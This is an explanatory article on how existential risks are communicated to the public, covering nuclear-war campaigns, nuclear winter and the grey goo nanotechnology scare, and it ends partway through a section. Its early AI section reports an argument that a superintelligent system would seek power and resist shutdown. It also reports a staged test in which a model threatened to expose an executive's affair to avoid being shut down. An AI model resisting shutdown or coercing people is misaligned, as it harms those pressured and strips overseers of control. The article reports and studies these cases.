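# Communicating existential risk to the public

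## What existential risks are and how they differ from ordinary political issues

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In the second case, people survive but never recover, for instance because civilisation collapses and nobody can rebuild it. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of vast worldwide harm, which humanity may survive. The same hazard can be either, depending on how badly things go. The Black Death killed about a third of Europeans, and Europe recovered. A plague that killed a third of people worldwide would be a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one. The hazards usually listed include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, super-volcanoes and advanced AI.

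Scientists and campaigners have warned the public about existential risks since the first nuclear weapons, and they still disagree about how to do it. Part of the difficulty is that these risks fit badly with how democracies make decisions.

The worry about AI centres on superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task. Noy and Uher (2022), in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, a survey of catastrophic risks for economists, set out the usual argument. Nobody currently seems to know how to write human values into a computer, so a very capable system may pursue something other than what people want. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference, so even a system without malice would have a reason to gather power and resist being switched off. If it can also outthink the people trying to stop it, they may not get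 a second chance.

Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician and economist, gives a small-scale example in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury. The AI company Anthropic ran a simulation in which a model handling a company's email discovered that an executive planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal his affair unless he relented. The test was staged, and the harm it involved was far short of extinction. Noy and Uher call the extinction scenarios hypothetical and acknowledge that some observers worry more about AI's less extreme harms.

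### Why politics has trouble with them

Road safety is an ordinary political issue and has nearly everything that extinction lacks, including a long record of past cases. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has fatality data going back to 1975 and counts a death if it follows within 30 days of the crash. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths in 2025, 6.7% fewer than in 2024, and breaks the estimate down by state and by month. Bereaved parents can testify to legislators. A county that puts up a crash barrier mostly protects the people who drive past it, many of whom pay for it and vote there.

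There is no record of past human extinctions, and the academic review *Extinction of the human species* points out that extinction would take events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent. Some hazards have left more evidence than others. Geologists can study old super-eruptions and historians can study old plagues, but Noy and Uher single out AI as the risk that researchers cannot measure from past data.

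The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls the political problem posed by rare catastrophes the "tragedy of the uncommons". Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, contrasts it with the familiar "tragedy of the commons", in which people deplete a shared resource. Societies can escape that kind of trap by living through it and learning to act together. Rare catastrophes give them little chance to learn this way, and extinction gives them none because no one would survive it. In a lecture summarised in CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Wiener treats this inability to learn from experience as a reason to take precautions.

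Without a record, the probabilities rest on judgement, and the judgements differ a great deal. The annual chance of a house fire is about 1 in 300, and an insurer can price it. For existential catastrophe, Leigh has to rely on estimates such as those of the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the total risk over the coming century at one in six and the risk from AI at about one in ten. He also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate for extinction, or for a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5% or 10% depending on how the question was worded. Other collections of estimates range from zero to more than 20%, so a politician can find an expert to support almost any number in that range.

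Existential risks also differ from ordinary political issues in who benefits from reducing them. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if Washington pays for a safeguard that protects everyone, about 96% of the living beneficiaries do not vote in American elections. Every other government has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay, which is why the Future of Humanity Institute's *Existential Risks* (2017) expects individual nations to underinvest. The people with most at stake may not exist yet, and future generations, as Leigh observes, cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. Road-safety campaigners can organise bereaved families, but extinction has left none and never will. Meanwhile, the firms that would bear the cost of new rules already exist and can hire lobbyists.

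Success in preventing an existential risk is also hard to show. US road deaths fell for the fifteenth quarter in a row at the end of 2025, and officials can point to that decline. When a government tightens control over dangerous pathogens or powerful AI systems and prevents a catastrophe, the result looks the same as if the danger had been imaginary. Leigh concludes that politics favours rescue, which voters can see, over prevention.

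These are differences of degree. Acting on climate change also costs money now and benefits foreigners and people not yet born. But climate advocates can point to a temperature record and flooded towns, and advocates working on the risk of extinction from AI have nothing equivalent to show.

### What a 10% risk looks like from two sides

Suppose that the chance of human extinction over the next hundred years is 10%, and that the risk is the same every year. Call the yearly risk *p*. Humanity gets through all hundred years with probability (1 − *p*)^100, and this has to equal 0.9. So

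*p* = 1 − 0.9^(1/100) ≈ 0.00105,

or about 0.1% a year, roughly 1 in 950.

The Census Bureau's *Growth in the U.S. Resident Population* gives a population of 341.8 million for July 2025. The 36,640 road deaths therefore amount to a risk of about 0.011% a year, or 1 in 9,300. On these assumptions, the average American is about ten times as likely to die this year in human extinction as in a road crash.

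An analyst will probably convert the risk into expected deaths. A yearly risk of 0.105% to every American means about 360,000 expected deaths a year in the United States, ten times the number killed on the roads. For a world of 8 billion people, it means more than 8 million a year, not counting people who would otherwise have been born later. Over an eighty-year life, the risk adds up to about 8%. Since the United States already has a federal agency for road safety, it would seem to have strong reason to spend heavily on reducing this larger risk.

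A voter's best reason to doubt this comparison is that the 10% is somebody's opinion, whereas the road figure is based on counted deaths. Converting that opinion into a yearly figure makes it look more precise than it is. The alarming result depends on the 10% estimate. If the true risk over the century is 1%, the yearly figure drops to about 0.01% and the two dangers are roughly equal. If it is 0.1%, the roads are ten times more dangerous.

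Waiting does little to settle the argument either. Even if the 10% estimate is right, humanity has about a 99% chance of getting through any given decade without an existential catastrophe, so believers and sceptics both expect the next ten years to pass without one.

The constant rate is also a simplification, and a poor one for AI, since the danger would presumably cluster around the years in which somebody builds a superintelligence. Someone who places the same 10% risk within the next twenty years should use a rate of 0.5% a year for that period. A single yearly average hides this disagreement about timing, which may be the one that matters to a government deciding what to do this year.

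And a voter who accepts the number may still have no use for it. Road risk comes with instructions: wear the belt, slow down, don't drink. Here there is little to do except support a policy, and one person has almost no influence over a global problem. Leigh points out that the private return on learning about it is therefore tiny. Researchers on persuasion would say that the number lacks efficacy, the belief that a proposed response would work and that one is able to carry it out or bring it about. (Whether people can feel the difference between harms of such different sizes, a difficulty known as scope neglect, is a separate question.)

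The voter's doubts are reasonable, but they do not mean the risk is zero. Someone who has no good grounds for putting the risk at 10% has no better grounds for putting it at 0.01%.

### Concern, salience and two ways to fail

People can believe a warning about an existential risk and still vote on other issues. Concern is whether people say an issue worries them when a pollster asks, while salience is how high they rank it among the problems that matter to them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern about AI was much higher than its salience. Around 60% of people in various polls said that loss of control over AI concerned them, yet respondents in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People can say they are worried about many issues at once, but they have to choose between them when ranking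 them, as they do in an election.

The gap matters because when few people rank an issue highly, officials and lobbies have more room to settle it among themselves. However, Trippenbach and colleagues did their fieldwork in June 2025, and the polls and elections of 2026 have since cast doubt on the idea that the public is indifferent. Even so, people may rank AI higher because of their jobs or their children rather than the risk of extinction.

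Advocates who try to close the gap fear two failures. One is trivialising, which means making a grave risk seem minor, comic or fictional. This has already happened to the comparison with car crashes. Geier (2016) reported a version of it in *Fortune* magazine, in *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes, You’re Just Going to Die*, using a 0.1% yearly extinction risk from a British review of the economics of climate change. The article opens with "Here's a cheery thought", and a reader could easily remember the joke and forget the risk. Films do something similar when they lead people to picture killer robots.

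The other failure is disengagement, in which people hear the warning and turn away because they find it unbearable or think nothing can be done. When this follows repeated warnings of disaster, writers call it apocalypse fatigue. Trippenbach and colleagues expect disengagement from the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book on superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They cite psychological research in which reminders of death make people defensive, and they mention that in cancer care even people who love each other are reluctant to talk about dying. This is an inference from other settings, and people may respond differently to a slogan about everyone's death than to a conversation about their own.

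A lighter tone makes a message about existential risk easier to bear, but also easier to dismiss. If the tone is too grave, the message may drive away the people it was meant to persuade. Much of the dispute among advocates is therefore about framing, which means choosing which aspect of an issue to put first.

Some would state the extinction risk plainly, since people cannot demand protection from a danger they have never been told about. Others, including Trippenbach and colleagues, would start from present concerns such as jobs and children, and use the resulting public pressure to win rules against the extreme risks as well. A third group would focus on persuading officials in terms governments already use, such as national security or the cost-benefit analysis that Leigh applies to extinction. Some critics would keep extinction out of public debate, often because they accept the distraction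 hypothesis, the idea that talk of extinction from AI draws concern away from the AI harms people already see or expect soon.

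## Nuclear war: the first public campaigns about human extinction

Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb were among the first to warn a mass audience that humanity might wipe itself out. In 1945 Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and a group at the University of Chicago founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and its magazine first appeared that December. In 1947, according to the Nuclear Museum, the editors wanted a wider readership and a cover like that of *Life* magazine, but had little money. Martyl Langsdorf, an artist married to one of the bomb's physicists, drew a clock at seven minutes to midnight for the cover and did not charge for it.

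Langsdorf set the Doomsday Clock to seven minutes to midnight because, she said, "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' history of the clock. Later settings were judgements about world events, and for decades the Bulletin's first editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, made them. He hoped to "frighten men into rationality", according to *What is the Doomsday Clock?* (Atkins, 2023). But when the editors moved the clock to three minutes to midnight after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, they explained that they did not expect an attack within a month or a year. They told Americans only that they had "reason to be deeply alarmed", according to Design Observer.

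The Doomsday Clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991. In January 2026 the *Bulletin* moved it to 85 seconds, the closest ever, and its board now considers climate change, biological threats and AI as well as nuclear weapons. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) lists steps for governments to take, such as new arms talks between the US and Russia, and asks citizens to demand them. Nobody can test whether the clock's setting is correct. It has stood minutes from midnight for most of its 79 years, which seems likely to cause apocalypse fatigue, although the clock has remained famous.

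### One world, or the end of war

The early campaigners made sweeping demands. In 1946, the Federation of American Scientists published *One World or None*, a book that urged readers to support international control of atomic energy. It sold about 100,000 copies. One contributor, the physicist Philip Morrison, had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima. He described the same explosion over Manhattan so that Americans would picture streets they knew.

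The hydrogen bomb brought human extinction to public attention. The philosopher Bertrand Russell warned of it in a BBC broadcast in December 1954, which led to a joint statement with Einstein and other scientists the following July, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*. Russell and Einstein (1955) complained that the public still thought of nuclear war as the loss of cities. If everybody in London, New York and Moscow died, they wrote, the world might recover within a few centuries, but fallout from many hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". Decades later, philosophers would call the first outcome a global catastrophe and the second an existential one.

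The Manifesto reports finding no expert who called the worst outcome certain and none who could rule it out. It suggests that people failed to respond because the word "mankind" felt vague and they did not imagine their own children and grandchildren dying. Yet the remedy it proposes is almost as vague. It urges governments to acknowledge that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle their disputes peacefully. Readers who agreed could do little except subscribe to a resolution saying so. Russell and Einstein considered a ban on nuclear weapons only a first step, because countries would build them again once a war began.

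### Milk teeth and the test ban

The campaign against nuclear testing gave people a smaller demand to make. Fallout contains strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body handles much like calcium. It settled on pasture, passed into cows' milk and lodged in children's bones and teeth. From 1958, scientists and volunteers in St. Louis asked parents to send in their children's milk teeth for measurement, and eventually collected some 300,000. Early results, published in *Science* in 1961, showed rising levels of strontium-90 in the teeth of children born as testing increased. In 1962, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) ran an advertisement with the words "Dr. Spock is worried", which showed the paediatrician Benjamin Spock looking down at a small girl.

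In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The campaign's influence on the treaty is hard to judge, since the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers only months before. Parents got the reduction in fallout they had asked for, because the superpowers moved their tests underground, but the arsenals kept growing. The historian Paul Boyer described the years after the treaty as a shift from activism to apathy.

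The milk-teeth campaign mobilised families over a harm to their children, but much of the energy faded once governments had dealt with that harm, even though the danger described in the Manifesto remained. This complicates the case for starting with present harms.

### Did people shut the threat out?

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton attributed apathy about nuclear war to "psychic numbing". In 1962 he interviewed about 75 survivors of Hiroshima. Many told him that amid the dead and dying they had quickly stopped feeling anything, although they could see clearly what was happening. Lifton saw this numbing as a defence that protects people at first but harms them if it persists. He later argued that people who have never been near a bomb also know that a nuclear war could kill them, but shut out the threat because it is too large to feel.

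The interviews give too little support for the second step, because the survivors had shut out something in front of them, whereas an American in the 1980s had only a possibility to consider. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the psychologist Susan Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies of ordinary adults, mostly surveys. Respondents in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and a Chicago sample put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Still, most people seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing about it.

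Fiske compared the average citizen to a friend with cancer who had a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend believed that she could not change the odds, and got on with her life. Some people called her brave and others said she was in denial. No one could tell from her calm alone who was right. Fiske warned that researchers who worried about nuclear war professionally might be attributing their own alarm to everyone else.

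Fiske found a better clue in the people who did act. Anti-nuclear activists thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day and believed that citizens could help prevent it. Survivalists, who stocked shelters, believed that nobody could prevent a war but that they could live through one. Most people believed neither. On this account, they did not act because they lacked efficacy, the belief that they could make a difference, and their inaction was reasonable if they were right about their influence. Low efficacy explains the inaction without assuming a hidden terror, but Fiske did not rule out numbing, since nobody had yet done in-depth interviews with a representative sample. Writers today also use "psychic numbing" more broadly to mean indifference to large-scale suffering, as Lemeshko does in *Psychic Numbing and Climate Change*.

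### The Nuclear Freeze

In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg drafted a simple demand that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. People could support it without knowing anything about missiles or wanting their own country to disarm first.

*‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the period's best-known nuclear film, cites polls from 1982 in which as many as eight in ten people supported a nuclear freeze. About as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one. That June, between 500,000 and 750,000 people marched in New York. Organisers tried to look like neighbours rather than radicals. One proposed adopting the American flag, and leaders of the Freeze and SANE wanted advertisements to carry local telephone numbers, answered by local organisers.

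Officials also described nuclear war in household terms, but to make it less frightening. Thomas K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defence, recommended digging a hole and covering it with doors and dirt, and said that with "enough shovels to go around" everyone would survive. A Defense Department film suggested sheltering under a work bench. Trivialising the threat was government policy, and it gave the Freeze campaign some of its best material.

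Fiske puts support for a mutual nuclear freeze at 77%, with little difference by sex, age, income or education. Yet Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, carried 49 of the 50 states in November 1984. People who supported the freeze when a pollster described it were also voting on other issues. Public support in the AI polls of 2026 therefore doesn't mean that the argument is won.

### What *The Day After* changed

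On 20 November 1983 the ABC network showed *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear weapons strike Kansas City and the survivors around Lawrence, Kansas, slowly sicken. Overpeck puts the audience at about 100 million. Before the broadcast, freeze groups obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties, conservatives predicted hysteria, and some psychiatrists advised against watching alone. Researchers had enough notice to question people before the film aired, so it is one of the best-studied warnings of its kind.

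*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports random national telephone surveys conducted before and after the film *The Day After* on the evening it was broadcast. It also examines messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups. The film did not transform views on armaments or nuclear war, and no new crusade followed. The one surprise was a rally behind President Reagan. However, surveys taken the same night can measure only first reactions.

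Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. They asked about feelings and intentions as well as policy, and found much more change. Nuclear war was more salient after the broadcast. People rated their chances of surviving it lower, had less desire to survive it, and had less faith that their own actions could help prevent it. Yet they were also more likely to say they intended to act against nuclear war, especially if they had seen the film.

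Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the controversy had contributed to the effect. This is plausible, but other news may have contributed too. Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, and a before-and-after survey cannot easily separate the effect of the walkout from that of the controversy.

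Fiske cites more than a dozen reports, many of them conference papers, and none found an effect on people's preferences about nuclear policy. The increased salience of nuclear war faded within several weeks. She interprets the evidence as showing no change in political efficacy, while Schofield and Pavelchak report a fall in people's sense of personal efficacy. Nobody seems to have found a rise in either. People's actions also differed from their intentions. Some contacted anti-nuclear groups, but mostly to ask for information. The predicted panic did not occur, and Overpeck reports that the telephone lines set up for distraught viewers received few calls.

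Part of the explanation is that most Americans already supported a freeze, so there was little room for support to grow. The film also recommended no policy. Straight after it ended, Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC and told viewers that preventing such a war was the very reason the United States kept nuclear weapons. Freeze campaigners drew the opposite conclusion from the same scenes. A frightening story with no demand attached was available to both sides. (Whether fear itself makes people stop listening is a separate question, with its own research.)

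### The film and Reagan

Larger claims about the film's influence concern Reagan, who saw it at Camp David in October, before the public did. Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) credits the film and other events of that autumn with a "stark reversal" in his rhetoric and policy. David Craig, a television producer interviewed in GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), has written a book arguing that the film helped end the Cold War.

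In a diary entry reproduced in The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America*, Reagan wrote that the film "left me greatly depressed". But he concluded in the same entry that America must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and see that there was never a nuclear war. He kept deploying new missiles in Europe and sped up research on missile defence, and Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable change in his foreign policy.

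Reagan did speak more softly about the Soviet Union in January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles. But by then he had learned that a NATO exercise in November 1983 had alarmed Moscow, and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power. Military History Now itself describes Reagan as a nuclear abolitionist before he saw the film. The film probably strengthened a conviction he already held. The surveys of viewers cannot show how it affected him, because they measured only the public's reactions.

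### Nuclear winter

Three weeks before the broadcast, the astronomer Carl Sagan had given the public a new reason to think nuclear war could cause human extinction. In *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers, he described what he and four colleagues called nuclear winter. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for months and cool the ground. In their central case, a war of 5,000 megatons, temperatures across most land fell to between −15 and −25°C. They had shown the work to other scientists that spring, but their paper did not appear in *Science* until 23 December, after millions of people had heard its conclusion.

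The calculation used a simple model that treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it left out winds and the oceans that would keep coasts warmer. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported in *Foreign Affairs* that a three-dimensional model gave much milder cooling, which was very unlikely to cause extinction. They still thought damage to harvests could threaten people far from the war. The same year Russell Seitz argued in *The National Interest* that politics had driven the science all along. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells might disrupt agriculture in South Asia. The smoke stayed low and its effects remained regional, which gave the critics another argument.

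The loss of credibility is easier to trace among commentators than among the public. Powell, in a master's thesis on the period, finds from surveys that Americans' expectation of nuclear war peaked in 1982, before the nuclear winter theory or *The Day After* appeared. But those surveys measured how likely people thought a war was, while nuclear winter was a claim about how bad it would be.

Newer climate models have since produced severe cooling again, and a 2022 study in *Nature Food* estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia. Researchers at Los Alamos, however, think that fires would lift far less soot. Sagan may have been right about the mechanism but wrong to put extinction first. That emphasis made a revision from extinction to mass famine look like a retraction, although famine on that scale would be worse than anything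 in recorded history.

### What Hiroshima supplied

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nuclear campaigners had an advantage that people warning about AI lack. Everybody had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and in 1983 millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The public could relate the threat to something they or their parents had lived through.

This is right about the weapon but less so about extinction. Hiroshima proved that one bomb could destroy a city, but not that many bombs would destroy humanity. Russell and Einstein had to argue for that, just as people warning about AI do now. The photographs also didn't make the danger vivid to most Americans, few of whom had lived in a bombed city. When Fiske and her colleagues asked people to describe nuclear war, the answers contained about twice as much abstract content as concrete, and more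 about ruined buildings than about people. Survivors of Hiroshima, by contrast, spoke almost entirely of human misery. Trippenbach and colleagues also credit *The Day After* with affecting public opinion and policy, which is more than the audience studies support.

The larger advantage was that both sides accepted the danger. Reagan said the film told people what they already knew, that nuclear war would be horrible. He and the Freeze disagreed about how to prevent it. Campaigners warning of a danger with no precedent must first persuade people that it exists, and can spend years doing so before anyone discusses a remedy.

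Some campaigners now warn about AI and nuclear weapons together. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican in July 2026 to warn that the two were jointly eroding human control, and called on the public to mobilise. Campaigners can cite Hiroshima to support the warning about nuclear weapons. It is much less help to those worried about a superintelligence that would not need such weapons, and it was no help to those who warned of grey goo.

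## Nanotechnology and the grey goo warning

People who warned of grey goo feared that tiny self-replicating machines would consume the living world, though nobody had built such a machine or knew how to. The idea still reached newspapers, a bestselling novel and the heir to the British throne within twenty years, and by then the man who introduced it was trying to retract it.

### Molecular manufacturing

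Most manufacturing cuts, melts or mixes trillions of atoms at once, with little control over any one of them. In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation* that people would learn to build with individual molecules instead. A machine smaller than a cell, which he called an assembler, would hold a reactive molecule in the right place until it bonded, then add the next. As evidence, he pointed to ribosomes, the molecular machines in every living cell that build proteins by following instructions copied from DNA. Drexler expected engineers to start with proteins and move on to tougher machines that could make almost anything. He later called this molecular manufacturing, because other researchers had begun using his word "nanotechnology" for fine particles and coatings.

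A single assembler placing a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to make a gram of carbon, so a factory would need enormous numbers of them. Drexler proposed having assemblers build more assemblers. In a passage reproduced in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of the subject, he imagined one that copies itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium.

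Grey goo is what might result if a self-replicating machine that could feed on ordinary organic matter escaped into the wild. Its numbers would double with every generation, and living things would become its food or its competitors. Drexler thought living things might lose to such machines. Solar cells already captured sunlight more efficiently than leaves, so artificial plants could crowd out real ones with foliage that no animal can eat. Artificial bacteria that ate anything could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a line that the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, still quotes.

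The machines need not be grey or gooey. Drexler explained in the book that he meant the name to suggest that something able to wipe out life could still be less interesting than a weed. The joke was good, but it made the name a poor choice for a warning, and in 2004 he told *Nature* that he wished he had never used it.

### How fast could it happen?

Assume that a replicator consists of a billion carbon atoms, which weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg, and that it doubles every 1,000 seconds. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or 5.5 × 10¹⁴ kg. Turning all of that into replicators would require

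*N* = 5.5 × 10¹⁴ / (2 × 10⁻¹⁷) ≈ 2.8 × 10³¹

of them. Starting from one, this takes log₂ *N* ≈ 104 doublings, or about 29 hours. After the first ten hours there would be 69 billion replicators, which together would weigh about a milligram. The remaining 19 hours would finish off the biosphere. Somebody watching would see nothing wrong for most of the time available to stop it.

But this assumes that the replicators never run short of energy or food. Suppose that building a kilogram of them takes 100 megajoules, about twice what burning a kilogram of petrol releases. The last doubling would then use energy more than 200 times as fast as the Earth absorbs sunlight. Even if the replicators captured all of that sunlight, the whole job would take about five days, and in practice they would capture far less. They could burn some of the material they consumed, but that would leave less to build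 with. Replicators surrounded by other replicators would also have nothing to consume, so only those at the edge could keep copying, and growth would be limited by how fast the edge could advance.

These limits might slow the disaster from a day to weeks or months, and the waste heat would give people a better chance of noticing, but they don't rule it out. The weaker part of the argument is its assumption that someone could build the first machine, which the doubling arithmetic cannot show. Bacteria can also double in about 20 minutes, but they haven't consumed the world, because they starve, dry out or get eaten. An artificial replicator would have to do better than bacteria while finding its own food, digesting many different materials and carrying everything needed to copy itself.

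### From *Wired* to the Royal Society

According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, writers had worried about machines that reproduce in every decade since the 1910s. Drexler's version of this worry became widely known after April 2000, when Bill Joy published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, which made him hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He grouped self-replicating nanomachines with engineered organisms and intelligent robots, and proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous lines of work.

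Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002. According to University of Toronto Magazine, it features swarms of tiny, flying, evolving robots that infect people and cause them to melt. Baum's (2003) *Nanotechnology*, which introduces a debate in the trade weekly *Chemical & Engineering News*, names Joy's essay and Crichton's novel as the two notable examples of how the darker ideas reached the public.

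Around the same time the ETC Group, a small campaigning organisation based in Canada, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. It was concerned mainly about the nanoparticles that companies were already putting into products without proper safety tests. But its report also discussed runaway replicators, and in April 2003 British newspapers announced that Prince Charles had read it and was worried about grey goo. The following year the Prince wrote in the *Independent on Sunday* that he had never used the expression and did not believe tiny robots would devour the planet. He was worried about untested materials, and cited thalidomide. The headlines had linked both the Prince and the ETC Group to an extinction scenario, although both were mostly asking for product safety.

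The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. In an annex on grey goo in their July 2004 report, the academies said they had found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that self-replicating nanomachines were possible, and no mainstream interest in building them. Their main recommendations were that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals and that factories and laboratories avoid releasing them until more was known.

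The two academies also commissioned a survey, which found that some nine months after the stories about the Prince, only 29% of people in Britain had heard of nanotechnology and 19% could offer any definition of it. The grey goo scare therefore seems to have been largely confined to newspapers and to scientists who worried about how the coverage would affect the public.

### Drexler against Smalley

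American scientists had the same worry and more money at stake. The US government was setting up the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a multi-billion-dollar research programme. Richard Smalley, one of its leading advocates, was a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. He dismissed the danger as a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" that should not scare people away from nanotechnology. He also argued that assemblers could not work.

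Richard Smalley objected in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a machine would need many "fingers" to control every atom in a chemical reaction. The fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler replied in open letters that he had never proposed fingers, and that his machines would position whole reactive molecules and let them react through ordinary chemistry, much as enzymes do.

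The two men then debated this in an exchange that Baum introduced in December 2003. Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But enzymes need water, he wrote, and nothing that depends on water can build steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that he meant a factory with conveyors and positioning devices instead of a liquid, and no roaming robots. Smalley said that pushing two molecules together causes a reaction, but usually not the one you want.

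Smalley ended by changing the subject to children. He had recently spoken to about 700 school pupils near Houston, who had been asked to write essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek". He read the top 30 and reported that nearly half assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible, and that most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Thirty prize essays by young nanotechnology enthusiasts are poor evidence about children in general, but the accusation was effective because it made Drexler defend having spoken at all.

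Neither Drexler nor Smalley won the scientific argument. The New Atlantis (2004) said that they were talking past each other and that nobody had sustained a case against Drexler's more rigorous technical work. The Foresight Institute claimed that Smalley had conceded the main point by accepting enzyme-like tools, but this leaves out Smalley's objection about water. Smalley had not shown that molecular manufacturing was impossible, but Drexler was asking people to worry about the consequences of a machine he had supported with calculations and not demonstrated.

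Congress passed a nanotechnology act that same winter. The bill had included a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final version instead called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules come together by themselves. Scientists already knew that this happened. *Engines of Creation* describes biologists mixing the parts of a virus in a test tube and getting working viruses. An industry spokesman, Mark Modzelewski, explained the change by saying that neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions", according to the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*. Yet the act also ordered a study of responsible development that listed self-replicating machines among its topics, even though Congress had dropped the study of the technology that might produce them.

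In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) writes that researchers who worked on particles and coatings in these years could not deliver the miracles that the public associated with nanotechnology, and did not want to be blamed for the nightmares. The simplest response, in his account, was to dismiss both as nonsense. He says that molecular manufacturing became taboo in the United States for a decade, and that the organisers of the national initiative took care not to invite any speakers on it. Drexler was the injured party, so his description of other people's motives needs some caution, but Modzelewski's remark and the altered bill are both consistent with it.

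A National Research Council committee reviewed the technical ideas in 2006. It concluded that the performance of such systems could be calculated in theory "but not predicted with confidence", and called for experiments. Drexler welcomed this as an informed judgement at last, though it fell well short of an endorsement.

### The warning withdrawn

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a fellow advocate of molecular manufacturing, argued in the paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that a factory could build more factories without containing anything that replicates on its own. Such machinery would stay in one place, run on prepared chemicals and be unable to mutate. Like a lathe, it could not escape and live in a forest. The laws of physics would still allow someone to build a runaway replicator, but the work would be very hard and there would be little reason to do it.

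Weapons were different because governments would have good reason to fund them. Phoenix and Drexler wanted to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous replicator, and otherwise treated advanced nanotechnology as a problem of military competition and arms control. The press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), argued that scaremongering about grey goo distracted from deliberate abuse. A week later, in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that the scare had hampered rational debate.

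This argument was better than the one it replaced, but it came very late. Drexler had already described factories without free-living replicators in his 1992 technical book *Nanosystems*, which few people outside the field read. He also tended to understate his own part in the story. In a letter to a journal, he called the scenarios "popular fantasies" that grew out of "a few quite different statements" in his first book. *Engines* did say that sensibly designed replicators would be harmless, but it also contained the passage about reducing the biosphere to dust, which novelists did not have to change much.

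The replacement warning, about "deliberate misuse in the context of arms control," never caught on. It describes a more likely danger than grey goo, but few people would repeat the phrase in conversation.

### What balanced information did

By then the people who funded nanotechnology were instead asking how to keep the public from turning against it, as had happened with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Many assumed that people would support nanotechnology as they learned more about it, because in polls those who knew the most about it also viewed it most favourably. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, and his colleagues tested this "familiarity hypothesis" in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008).

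Researchers recruited 1,862 Americans for an online experiment. Some received no information about nanotechnology, while others read a balanced account of its possible risks and benefits. All said whether they thought the risks or the benefits were greater. The researchers had also measured participants' values on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualistic to communitarian.

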